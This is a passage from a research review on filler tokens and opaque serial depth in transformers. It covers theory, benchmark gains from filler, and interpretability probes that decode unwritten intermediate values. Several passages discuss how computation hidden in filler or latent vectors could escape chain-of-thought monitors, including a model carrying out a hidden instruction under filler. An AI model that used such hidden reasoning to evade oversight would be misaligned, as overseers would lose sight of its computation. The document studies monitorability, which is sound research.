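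In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) compared what the same kind of transformer can compute with and without filler. They first assumed that numbers have a constant number of bits, that arithmetic clamps values that are too large, and that vector dimension grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Under these assumptions, transformers with a polynomial number of pauses compute exactly the functions in AC0, which is TC0 without majority gates. Without pauses they compute only a strict subset of those functions, provided that the weights may differ for each input length.

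The argument for the gap depends on circuit size. A circuit can imitate a model without pauses with fewer gates than some fixed power of n, and some problems in AC0 need more gates than that. Pauses let the model simulate these larger circuits. Each pause represents a gate or a connection between gates, and two transformer layers carry out one layer of the circuit.

If precision instead grows with the logarithm of the input's length, pauses again let the model compute all of TC0. London and Kanade could not prove that a model without pauses computes less in this case, because the known limits on TC0 circuits were too weak. Under this more generous assumption, the advantage of dots in 3SUM therefore has experimental support but no proof.

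Their own experiment used parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. No two-layer model did better than chance when trained only on the final answer. They then trained the pauses on hints that the model could compute in parallel, such as whether the string contains at least five ones. The model with pauses did best. A normal model without pauses was guessing by 100 bits, although its hints were serial, because most of its positions could not see the whole string. Letting positions attend to later tokens gave nearly perfect accuracy up to 200 bits, so the benefit of pauses may come largely from having positions that can see the entire question.

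### Measuring depth between readable tokens

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a way to estimate the depth of a particular model, which theorems about ever longer inputs don't provide. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation path that doesn't pass through a readable bottleneck, such as a written token. They break the network into simple operations on at most two numbers and count the steps along the path. For example, adding eight numbers takes three steps, because four additions can happen at once, then two, then one.

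The true depth is the minimum over all circuits of reasonable size that compute the same function. Nobody can search all of these, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds from known circuits. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, the bounds run from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. The bound for the largest is 11,322 + 20 × log₂T, where T is the number of tokens. Doubling the number of tokens therefore adds 20 steps to this bound, whether the added tokens are dots or words.

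Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, gave a stricter rule for what counts as a readable bottleneck. The model must have learned to produce the tokens from material that people can understand, and developers must not have added new kinds of output or turned the tokens into a code for other data. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens, they estimate the depth as

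L × (4 × log₂d + log₂S + 17),

with each logarithm rounded up. For an invented model with 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 32,768 tokens, this gives 60 × (48 + 15 + 17) = 4,800 steps. Doubling the text raises it to 4,860, while doubling the layers raises it to 9,600.

Across open-weight models, Sheffield and colleagues found that depth closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly. No open model that reasons in text exceeded 17,000 steps. Depth rose roughly with the fourth root of the parameters active in each forward pass, so a model with sixteen times as many active parameters would be about twice as deep. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers keep scaling models in the same way, depth would grow about 22% a year.

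Closed models are harder to assess. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the computational depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, if those were shallower than GPT-4.

Changing the architecture could raise depth much faster. In latent reasoning, the model passes vectors from one step to the next instead of readable tokens. COCONUT, a method from Meta, feeds the final hidden vector back as the next input. The table shows the different designs applied to the invented 60-layer model.

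| Design | How depth builds up between readable tokens | Steps in the example |
|---|---|---:|
| Standard transformer | One forward pass | 4,800 |
| Looped transformer, four loops | One forward pass × number of loops | 19,200 |
| Latent reasoning, 1,000 steps | One forward pass × number of latent steps | 4,800,000 |
| Memory of unreadable vectors | Grows each time the model reads, processes and rewrites the memory | No fixed limit |

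### What the bounds leave open

The step counts depend on the rules for counting. Sheffield and colleagues allow more complex operations in one step and get 1,954 for the smallest Gemma 3 model, less than half the earlier bound. Their measure also gives a high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, largely because a repeated normalisation adds about 12,200 steps across the model's 61 layers. Each of these normalisations works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it could hardly carry out any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their measure.

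Even an exact depth would only be a limit on what a model could do. In the 3SUM experiments, the four-layer design had the capacity to use dots regardless of how it was trained, but it learned to use them only with the right examples. The theorems likewise establish that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. The gains that some recent large models get from filler without special training therefore have to be measured directly.

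The limits may also matter less at practical lengths than the theorems suggest. If the usual conjecture holds, no fixed number of layers is enough for every list of swaps. But a thousand swaps need only ten rounds of merging, which a 60-layer model might fit into one forward pass if it had learned the method.

A model with low depth can still do a lot of hidden computation. The 3SUM model had only four layers, but it could check every triple in a list of twelve while its text contained nothing but dots. Depth also doesn't measure whether a written trace is legible. Under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, a trace that has become garbled through ordinary training still counts as a readable bottleneck, so a model's trace could become unreadable to a monitor without changing the model's measured depth.

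## Large models given filler text before they answer

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, followed up Lanham's experiments and found no benefit from filler text for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* reports one exception, GPT-4. It gained about ten percentage points on GSM8K when it wrote out filler, such as the alphabet or the numbers up to 20, before answering, but it showed no clear gain on three other maths tasks. The GPT-3 models answered thirteen kinds of reasoning question from the Big-Bench Hard benchmark, and the experimenters measured the probability that each model gave to the correct answer. This measure can reveal an effect too small to change the answer itself.

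### Counting to 300 before answering

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, tested newer models on two sets of problems in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. One set consists of 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school contests. Greenblatt assembled it himself because Claude Opus 4.5 could already answer 80–90% of the problems in several well-known sets without a reasoning trace, and did no worse on the harder ones, which suggests that it had memorised answers. The other set consists of computer-generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations.

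Greenblatt began each prompt with ten solved examples and told the model to reply with only a number. In the filler condition, he added a line after the problem with the numbers from 1 up to some limit, and explained in the prompt that this gave the model extra space to process the problem. For Anthropic's models, he also forced the answer by starting the reply with "Answer:", a technique called prefilling. In another condition, he left out the filler and repeated the problem several times.

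| Prompt given to Opus 4.5 | Competition maths | Arithmetic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Problem once, no filler | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| Counting to 30 | 49.0% | 56.5% |
| Counting to 100 | 50.5% | 58.7% |
| Counting to 300 | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| Counting to 1,000 | 51.5% | 55.5% |
| Problem ten times, no filler | 51.5% | 59.8% |

Opus 4.5 answered about 53 more of the competition problems correctly with counting to 300 as filler. Greenblatt compared the same problems with and without filler, and the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was less than one in a million. Most of the gain came from the first 30 numbers, and counting to 3,000 did no better than counting to 100. The kind of filler hardly mattered, with accuracy at 50% for dots and 51% for placeholder Latin text.

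In a follow-up, Greenblatt tested whether the explanation in the prompt might have raised accuracy by making the model try harder. When the prompt promised filler but none was supplied, accuracy was 45.8%, almost the same as with neither the promise nor the filler. Supplying filler without explaining it gave 50.4%, and describing it as a distraction gave 51.1%. So the gain depended on the filler being there, not on what the model was told about it.

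Eight of the seventeen models that Greenblatt tested this way, including four Claude models and two Gemini models, did significantly better on competition maths with filler. GPT-4 did not improve significantly, rising only from 16.6% to 16.9%, so its earlier gain on GSM8K may have been specific to that test.

Repeating the problem helped some models that filler did not. Five copies raised the score of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, by 4.2 points on competition maths, while counting to 300 raised it by 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Repetition adds length, but it may also help the model understand the question, because the model can use the whole first copy when processing each word of the second. The gain from repetition is therefore a less clean measure of the length effect than the gain from counting.

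### Questions that chain several facts

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) then tested questions in which each step depends on the one before. For example, he asked which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon, without writing down the 86. He wrote the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score under 5%.

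Counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 17% to 31% on two-step questions but only from 5% to 7% on three-step questions. Every model was at or near chance on four-step questions.

Filler helps with a chain of facts even though it adds no serial depth. A large model has dozens of layers, so two lookups should fit into one pass. Without filler, the model might fail because it finds the first fact too late or too weakly to use it in the second lookup, and extra positions could make that less likely. The near-chance scores on four-step questions are consistent with a limit on depth that filler can't remove. Greenblatt also asked models to add several unrelated facts, which they can look up in parallel. They did better on these sums than on chains with the same number of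 facts, though the difference was smaller than he had expected.

The Gemini figures are less reliable than the Claude ones because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off. Greenblatt prefilled its replies, limited them to 20 tokens, and marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back with it. He put the chance that undetected reasoning had greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%. On a related set of questions, Gemini 3 Pro often gave invalid responses without filler. If that happened here too, some of the gain from filler could come from the model following the format more often. On arithmetic, ten copies of the problem raised its score from 53% to 68%, but filler lowered it to 32%, a fall that is hard to explain by a lack of computation.

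### Thirteen models on the same problems

Baherwani and colleagues made a more systematic comparison in July 2026. They used three tasks: multiplying two four-digit numbers, evaluating arithmetic expressions like Greenblatt's, and counting the variables that a short piece of code assigns. They chose four-digit numbers because most models can multiply three-digit numbers without a reasoning trace, while five-digit numbers are too hard for them. Every condition within a task used the same 1,000 problems.

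The experimenters tried seventeen kinds of filler, including counting, prime numbers, digits of pi, animal names, American states and random characters. They adjusted each sequence to take up about the same number of tokens in the model being tested. The prompt usually contained ten solved examples with the same filler. Where possible, the experimenters placed the filler and the word "Answer:" in the model's reply, so the model produced only the number.

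The comparison of thirteen models used counting from 1 to 100 as filler, about 200 tokens. It covers only the other two tasks because most of the models could already count variables almost perfectly. The table gives a selection, with an asterisk marking models that do not allow prefilling.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Change | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler | Change |
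|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | +11.2 | 71.8% | 81.8% | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | +8.7 | 61.0% | 65.8% | +4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | +10.7 | 96.0% | 97.0% | +1.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | −1.8 | 70.6% | 77.9% | +7.3 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | +1.5 | 42.2% | 39.2% | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | −1.3 | 69.6% | 69.2% | −0.4 |
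| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% | 91.7% | +30.0 | 65.7% | 72.8% | +7.1 |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% | 99.9% | +0.1 | 98.5% | 100.0% | +1.5 |

Some of these changes are probably noise. Baherwani and colleagues report margins of error that are mostly about 1.5 points, which is one standard error for 1,000 problems. A 95% interval would be roughly twice as wide. Opus 4.5's gains and DeepSeek V3.2's gain on multiplication are well outside that range, but DeepSeek's loss on arithmetic is not. Neither of GLM-5's changes is statistically significant.

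Whether a model gains from filler depends heavily on the task. None of the seven open-weight models in the full comparison clearly gained on arithmetic expressions, though several gained on multiplication. But filler can help open-weight models with other calculations that take several steps. Brauer and colleagues found that it raised DeepSeek V3's score on systems of equations from 31% to 61%. Kimi K2.5, which its developers trained to reason at length, rose from 31% to 46% on the same task but gained nothing on arithmetic expressions.

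In a separate test, filler also helped Opus 4.5 carry out a simple hidden instruction without making it less accurate on its main task.

### Where the thirty-point gain comes from

Opus 4.6's 30-point rise on arithmetic is the largest change in the comparison, but the paper's abstract mentions improvements of only up to 13 points. The figures differ because of which answers the experimenters counted.

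When an experimenter can't prefill the reply, the model may ignore the instruction and write out its working. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those responses because they contained a trace. But models write out their working more often on hard problems, so the remaining responses tend to be for easy ones. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 problems immediately and reasons in writing on the other 40. Discarding those 40 responses makes the model appear to have answered every problem correctly.

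Opus 4.5 shows how large this effect can be, because the experimenters could test it with and without prefilling. When the model produced the counting itself, it also wrote out reasoning in 61% of its arithmetic responses, and it scored 67.4% on the rest. With prefilling, it almost never wrote out reasoning and scored 57.0%. Selecting easier problems had added about ten points, nearly as much as the filler uplift.

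About 90% of Opus 4.6's responses contained written reasoning. Its score with filler, 91.7%, has a margin of 3.1 points. If that margin is also one standard error, the score comes from only about 80 problems, while the same calculation gives about 400 for its score without filler. Most of the 30-point gain could then come from comparing two different sets of problems, so the gain is not evidence that Opus 4.6 uses filler three times as well as Opus 4.5.

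### Why the choice of filler matters

If filler helped only by adding positions, two fillers of the same length should help about equally. That is roughly true of Opus 4.5. Nearly all seventeen kinds of filler raised its accuracy and none lowered it, although random characters helped on arithmetic but not on multiplication.

In Qwen3-235B, filler's effect on accuracy depended on both the kind of filler and the number of solved examples in the prompt. Some kinds, such as random numbers and digits of pi, lowered multiplication accuracy the most when there were no examples but gave some of the best results with five or ten. At one filler length, thirteen of the seventeen kinds lowered accuracy without examples, while all seventeen raised it with ten examples, by 2.1 points on average.

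Examples may matter because they show the model that filler comes before an ordinary answer. Without them, a model given random digits after a multiplication problem could treat the digits as part of the problem. The differences between fillers also shrank with more examples. With 100 filler tokens, the standard deviation of the uplift across the seventeen kinds of filler fell from 5.2 points with no examples to 1.2 with ten.

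Ten examples are not always enough. Qwen3.5-397B had ten in its prompt when lists of animals or fruits led it to write long replies and its performance on multiplication collapsed. Baherwani and colleagues also mixed animal names with Fibonacci numbers, after finding that Fibonacci numbers alone slightly helped the model. It still produced extremely long outputs when animal names made up a quarter or more of the mixture.

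The order of the filler can matter too. Brauer and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3 on sums that combined one recalled fact with a given number. Dots, counting and the alphabet raised its score from 54% to about 72%, while scrambled numbers or letters raised it about ten points less. Scrambling doesn't change the amount of computation, so the lower score must come from how the model handles an unpredictable sequence. An experimenter who tries only one unsuitable filler could wrongly conclude that a model doesn't benefit from extra length.

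### Filler that cannot draw on the question

Baherwani and colleagues also tested directly whether Qwen3-235B was working on the question at the filler positions. They used attention masking, which prevents chosen positions from drawing on others. On multiplication without examples, the model scored 57.3% with no filler and 60.9% with counting as filler. It still scored 60.7% when masking kept the filler from drawing on any earlier text, including the question.

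The filler positions had no access to the numbers in that condition, so they could not have computed anything about the multiplication. The gain must have come from something else, such as a change in how the answer position spreads its attention or in how far it is from the question. Shi and colleagues got a similar result with slashes before the question.

Other masks gave less clear results, and no single path through the model's attention accounted for the gain from filler. With ten examples in the prompt, the model scored 64.0% without filler and 67.6% with random numbers as filler. Blocking the filler from attending to the examples lowered the score to 66.1%, while blocking it from attending to the question had no measurable effect. These differences are small, and scores varied between runs. Accuracy without filler or examples was about 42% in one set of masking runs and 57.3% in another.

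Opus 4.5 may use filler differently. Its weights are not public, so outside researchers can't mask its attention, but they can put the filler before the question, where the model can't use it to process the question. On multiplication, repeating the word "pause" before the question raised Opus 4.5's score by 1.6 points, while the same filler after the question raised it by 8.9. On arithmetic, filler before the question lowered the score by 1.6 points, and filler after it raised the score by 6.7. Most of the improvement therefore depends on filler that can attend to the question, as would be expected if the model were using the filler to work on the problem. This test is weaker than masking because moving the filler also changes what comes immediately before the answer.

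### Comparing two fillers inside one model

Baherwani and colleagues studied Qwen3-235B further on the variable-counting task, where filler made of animal names raised accuracy a lot and Fibonacci numbers raised it only a little. They used activation patching, a method that copies internal vectors from one run into another. They ran the model with Fibonacci filler and, at a chosen layer, replaced the vectors at all the filler positions with those from a run with animal names. They measured how much of the accuracy gap this closed.

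Patching in the first 30 or so of the model's 94 layers closed more than 90% of the gap. The share closed fell to 54% at layer 50 and was slightly negative from layer 70 onwards. The early result is less informative than the later decline, because at the very bottom of the network a token's vector represents little more than the token itself. Replacing all the vectors there is almost the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animal names. The later decline suggests that by the upper layers, the rest of the model has already extracted the information it uses from the filler. Replacing the vectors at a single position had no meaningful effect at any layer.

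Baherwani and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct answer from the average of the vectors across the filler. At layer 75, the probe was right 70.0% of the time with animal names and 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers, compared with 56.0% without filler and 20% for guessing. So the answer was easier to decode with the more helpful filler. But a probe can find information that the model never uses, as they acknowledge. Brauer and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they recovered intermediate values at filler positions in other models and changed answers by swapping the stored keys and values there.

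### Training a model to use filler

Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B to imitate filler sequences that Opus 4.5 had produced. The model learned to write the sequences and became more accurate, but it was just as accurate without the filler. This makes sense if Opus 4.5 does the useful computation in its internal vectors, because the filler text is the same for every question and Qwen3-235B could not learn the computation from it.

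They also trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for a correct product and letting it choose its own filler. It soon preferred certain kinds. In a test on 10,000 problems after training, it scored 73.6% with random numbers as filler and 73.2% without filler, a difference that could be due to chance. The training had improved the model's multiplication but had not given it a lasting way to use the extra tokens.

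A further experiment shows that a model can depend on text being present without using its content. The model had to write one trace for each of two questions, and the experimenters penalised it for mentioning the second question in the first trace. It answered 96.5% of the second questions correctly. Deleting the first trace lowered this to 94.4%, but replacing the trace with a single random token fully restored the accuracy, so the drop was not due to losing hidden reasoning.

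### Filler compared with a written trace

Greenblatt's competition problems allow the clearest comparison between filler and a written trace. Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% with neither, 51.0% after counting to 300, and 90.6% with 12,000 tokens for reasoning. Filler therefore raised the score by 5.8 points, about 13% of the 45.4-point gain from the written trace.

The two conditions differ in length, since 300 numbers take up far fewer than 12,000 tokens. But more counting would probably not have closed the gap, because the model did slightly worse with 3,000 numbers than with 300. Extra length may still help more when the model also writes out its reasoning.

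For the chains of facts, Greenblatt reports a score with written reasoning only for Opus 4.5, which answered 96.8% of the questions correctly. If Gemini 3 Pro would have scored about the same with written reasoning, filler gave it 14 of the roughly 51 points it could have gained on two-step questions, and 16 of about 79 on three-step questions. These are larger shares than in maths, though they depend on the less certain Gemini figures. Baherwani and colleagues don't give scores with a trace, but they describe their uplift as small compared with what a written trace adds on the same problems.

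These tasks are becoming too easy to measure how much filler helps newer models. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the thirteen models compared, scored almost 100% on both tasks without filler, so it had little room to improve. It also doesn't allow prefilling, which makes that baseline uncertain. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that, without a reasoning trace, GPT-5.5 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person three minutes. Questions of about that difficulty would leave room for filler to raise its score.

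## What a model computes at the filler positions

A rise in accuracy shows that filler helps, but not what the model does with it. Brauer and colleagues investigated this in two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, whose internal states researchers can record. They chose questions where the model must work out an intermediate value without writing it down. They knew this value, so they could look for it at the filler positions.

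### Four tasks with an unwritten step

The table gives an example of each kind of question, with accuracy before and after adding filler. The first three tasks require the model to recall facts. The equations use nonsense variable names and random numbers, so the model has to compute every value from the prompt.

| Task | Example | Unwritten value | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
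| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 35 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Sum of two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 74 and 6 | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a recalled name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state | Chandigarh | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | 2 × cad − 29, where cad = 2 × bec − 21 and bec = 50 | 79 | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

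Kimi K2 had a slightly easier version of the equations. On sums of two facts, counting as filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy by only three points, but it corrected 135 of the model's 1,500 answers, or 9%. The filler must therefore also have made many correct answers wrong.

The filler must come after the question to produce these gains, but the model can write it itself. The reasoning model Kimi K2.5 followed an instruction to do so in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% when it wrote 25 dots and to 45.8% when it counted to 25. Discarding the other attempts could have skewed the sample towards easier questions, but the model reasoned in words in only 1% of attempts, far less often than Claude Opus 4.6 did in the earlier comparison.

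### Attention from the question to the answer

Brauer and colleagues measured how DeepSeek V3 divides its attention between positions when adding a number to one fact. Between 70% and 90% of the attention from the answer position went to the instructions and the solved examples, with or without filler.

Adding filler shifted some of the answer position's attention from the question to the filler. Without filler, the share going to the question peaked at 15.8%, at layer 40. With filler, it fell to 3–4% at that layer, while ten dots received 13% and a hundred dots received 18%. The filler positions gave 5–12% of their own attention to the question in the middle layers, and later dots also attended to earlier ones. Information could therefore pass from the question to the answer through the filler.

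Attention shares show where a position could be getting information, but not what that information is. Baherwani and colleagues found a gain from filler in Qwen3-235B even when the filler could not attend to the question, so not every gain depends on that attention.

### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the filler positions contain. The blogger nostalgebraist described this method in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. A transformer normally makes its prediction by multiplying the vector from its last layer by a fixed matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from an earlier layer, as if the network had stopped there.

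In one of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 had to continue a text that ended in "GPT-3, an aut". A middle layer's top prediction was "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor", and later layers predicted the correct "oregressive". The logit lens can work because each layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the layers' vectors in a common format. But nostalgebraist warned that the lens reveals only some of the information in a vector.

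Brauer and colleagues applied the lens at every layer and filler position and checked how often the highest-scoring number exactly matched the target value. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts with ten filler dots, the first fact appeared near the start of the filler, the second appeared further along, and the sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. Among the questions the model answered correctly, the best single reading found the first fact 78.7% of the time, at layer 50, and the second 57.8% of the time, at layer 51. The best reading for the first fact was at the label "Filler:", just before the dots, so the model had recalled that fact before reaching them.

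The sum was easiest to read at the answer position, where the lens found it 88.5% of the time at layer 59. This is less surprising, because the model is about to output the sum. When the model answered incorrectly, both facts were still readable but the sum was almost absent. The sum's absence is to be expected so close to a wrong output, but the presence of both facts suggests that the model recalled them and failed to add them. On questions about capital cities, the unwritten name was harder to find when the answer was wrong, so some of those errors probably came from failed recall.

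These readings do not seem to depend on the choice of lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which corrects for changes in format between layers. It estimates how a small change in a layer's vector would affect the model's output, averaged over many texts. When Brauer and colleagues tried this lens on the same questions, the best readings came from the same layers and positions, and the accuracies differed by no more than two points.

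### Moving stored filler between questions

A value could be readable at a filler position without affecting the answer. Brauer and colleagues tested for an effect with KV-cache transplants, which replace some of the keys and values the model stored for one question with those from another.

Suppose the target question asks for silicon's atomic number plus 93, which is 107, and the donor question asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 128. The experimenters run the model on both questions, then copy the donor's keys and values at the filler positions, at every layer, into the target's cache, leaving the target question itself in place. If the filler carries the recalled fact to the answer, 128 should become more likely.

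They did this with 500 pairs of questions and recorded the rank of the donor's answer among all the tokens the model could output next, where rank 1 is the model's first choice. With a hundred dots, the donor's answer moved from rank 96 to rank 11, but the model output it only 13% of the time. On the equations, where the model must compute the value, the donor's answer moved from rank 236 to rank 15, and the model output it 6.4% of the time. The transplant changed the target's answer in 34.7% of those pairs, usually to something that was neither the target's answer nor the donor's.

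The filler therefore affects the answer but doesn't fully determine it. One likely reason is that the answer position can still attend to the original question, which conflicts with the transplanted filler. Gurnee and colleagues got more complete swaps by changing one concept at every position in the text. When they replaced "spider" with "ant" inside a model giving the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, their swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Claude Opus 4.5. The models and questions were different, so the gap between these rates and 13% doesn't measure how much information lies outside the filler.

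The most convincing transplants targeted individual filler positions. Brauer and colleagues paired sums that had different first elements but the same second element, with 50 dots as filler. The label and other formatting brought the total to 53 positions. At 12 of these, the logit lens had found the first fact in more than 15% of questions. Transplanting all 53 positions moved the donor's answer up by 70 places. Transplanting only those 12 moved it up by 65, while transplanting the other 41 moved it up by just 12 and never made it the output. The results for the second fact were similar. Each fact therefore influenced the answer mainly through the positions where the lens had found it, which would be hard to explain if the readings were an artefact of the lens.

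### One forward pass across many positions

Brauer and colleagues also compared filler with a written trace by running DeepSeek V3 on 500 systems of equations without filler, with 25 dots, and with written reasoning in a fixed format. In the example from the table, the model starts from 50 and has to compute 100, 79, 158 and finally 129.

Without filler, the model computes the whole chain at the answer position in one forward pass, with the early values in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. Gurnee and colleagues observed a similar order in Opus 4.5 when it calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The first intermediate value, 21, became the lens's top reading around layer 71, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 in the final layers.

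With dots, the values appear in the same order through the layers, but they are spread across the filler positions. With a written trace, the model can work out 100, feed it back into the first layer and then work out 79, and each value appears just before the model writes it. The model does not feed values back this way with dots, so filler computation looks like one ordinary forward pass spread over more positions, as we would expect if filler adds room for parallel work but no serial depth.

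One possible reason accuracy nearly doubles is that the extra positions give the model several chances to form each value, and a later dot can use a value that an earlier dot formed in a lower layer. The experiment did not test this explanation. Brauer and colleagues describe the comparison as visual and based on a single task, and they do not claim to show that filler and written reasoning use different algorithms. Averaging over 500 questions could also hide an order that varies between questions.

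### Decoding values without knowing them in advance

The readings so far compare the model's internal states with a known value, which someone checking a model for hidden reasoning would not have. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) studied a related problem. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and used the logit lens to look for the English words behind the cipher.

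Brauer and colleagues built a decoder for filler, which has no text to translate. It needs no training and no correct answers, and works in four steps:

1. It records the model's vectors at every layer and filler position.
2. It applies the logit lens to the upper half of the network and subtracts each token's average probability across all questions. This generally helps to remove tokens that score highly whatever the question is, such as formatting, although some remain.
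3. It adds up the remaining scores over all these layers and positions and keeps the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
4. It gives the list to another language model, the judge, which says what number or concept the first model was thinking about. The judge sees neither the question nor the answer.

One list began with the Chinese character for boron, followed by "Neptune", "filler" and "93", and included "5", "Np" and "Californ" further down. Boron is element 5 and neptunium (Np) is element 93, so a judge can work out that the model was adding 5 and 93. The sum is 98, the atomic number of californium, which may explain "Californ".

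The table shows how often the decoder found the unwritten value on questions that the model answered correctly. In the middle column, success means that the value was among the top two tokens of the right type, such as numbers. In the last column, it means that the value was among the first two guesses of the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. For sums of two facts, success required finding both numbers.

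| Task and model | Top two tokens, no judge | Judge's first two guesses |
|---|---:|---:|
| One fact plus a number, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Sum of two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Sum of two facts, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| Letter of a recalled name, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter of a recalled name, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| System of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

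Brauer and colleagues tested whether a judge could do well just by guessing likely values for the task. When they gave the judge the token list from a different question, its success rate fell to about 1%, so the lists contain information about the particular question.

Two further controls tested how the judge used the list for sums of two facts. When the judge saw only the numbers, its success rate for DeepSeek V3 fell from 82.3% to 36.4%, about the same as with no judge. When the experimenters kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, the judge still named both correct numbers in 39.2% of cases. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge chooses among values already in the list instead of producing them itself. That is a little too strong, because in the second control the judge must have inferred the missing numbers from words such as the names of elements.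 Those words also came from the model's internal states, but the 82.3% partly reflects the judge's knowledge of chemistry.

The equations avoid this problem because their variable names mean nothing. The judge added almost nothing there, and the decoder still found the value in 82% of cases. When another number ranked first, it was usually the next step in the same calculation. On tasks like these, a monitor that reads internal states could supplement one that reads the trace.

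### Short tasks with known values

All four tasks are short, and each has an intermediate value that a word or number can express. The judge's instructions also specified how many numbers to look for, or that the answer was a concept or name. Someone examining an unfamiliar model might not know this, but would normally have the question, which the judge did not. Naming the kind of answer more precisely, such as "city", raised the judges' success on capitals by up to 13 points.

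A plan or an intention to deceive would be harder to find, since it may not correspond to any single token. The logit lens also misses computation in attention patterns or in parts of a vector that don't map onto the vocabulary. These experiments gave the models no incentive to hide their computation, and Brauer and colleagues leave open whether their decoder would work on a model trained to evade it.

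The results also don't fully explain the filler uplift. DeepSeek V3 answered about 24% of the two-fact questions correctly with filler, but filler had corrected its answers on only about 9% of the questions, so the model would probably have answered more than half of that 24% correctly without it. The decoder finds values at the filler positions on these questions too. A transplant can show that an answer depends on what the filler positions hold, but the model may sometimes use those positions for a calculation it could have done without them. Comparing the questions that filler corrected with those the model could already answer would help to show when the filler is necessary.

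The decoder also requires access to the model's internal vectors, so outside researchers cannot use it on the Claude and Gemini models that benefit from filler.

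## Models trained on swapped or shuffled traces

Filler such as dots can fail simply because it is unfamiliar to the model. An experimenter can avoid this by training a model from the start to write traces that belong to other problems. These swapped traces keep the format and rough length of real ones but are unrelated to the question.

### Search logs from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. A path is correct if every move goes to a neighbouring free cell and the last move reaches the goal.

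The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps an open list of cells it has reached but not yet explored from. At each step, it takes the cell with the lowest g + h, closes it, and adds its free neighbours to the open list. Here g is the number of moves from the start, and h is an estimate of the moves left, calculated as the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. The trace is a log of these steps. For example, "create 2 3 c1 c4" means that A* has reached cell (2, 3), one move from the start and an estimated four from the goal.

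These rules are exact, so a program can check a trace by replaying it. The checker rejects the whole trace at the first illegal step, such as exploring a wall or closing a cell that isn't on the open list. It also rejects a trace whose path differs from the plan the model gives.

Each model in the table trained on 500,000 mazes. For the swapped condition, the experimenters kept each maze and its correct plan but inserted the log of a search through a different maze. Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, while the cave and random-wall mazes can have them. The figures are percentages of plans that were correct.

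| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Cave | Random walls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wilson mazes, plans only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
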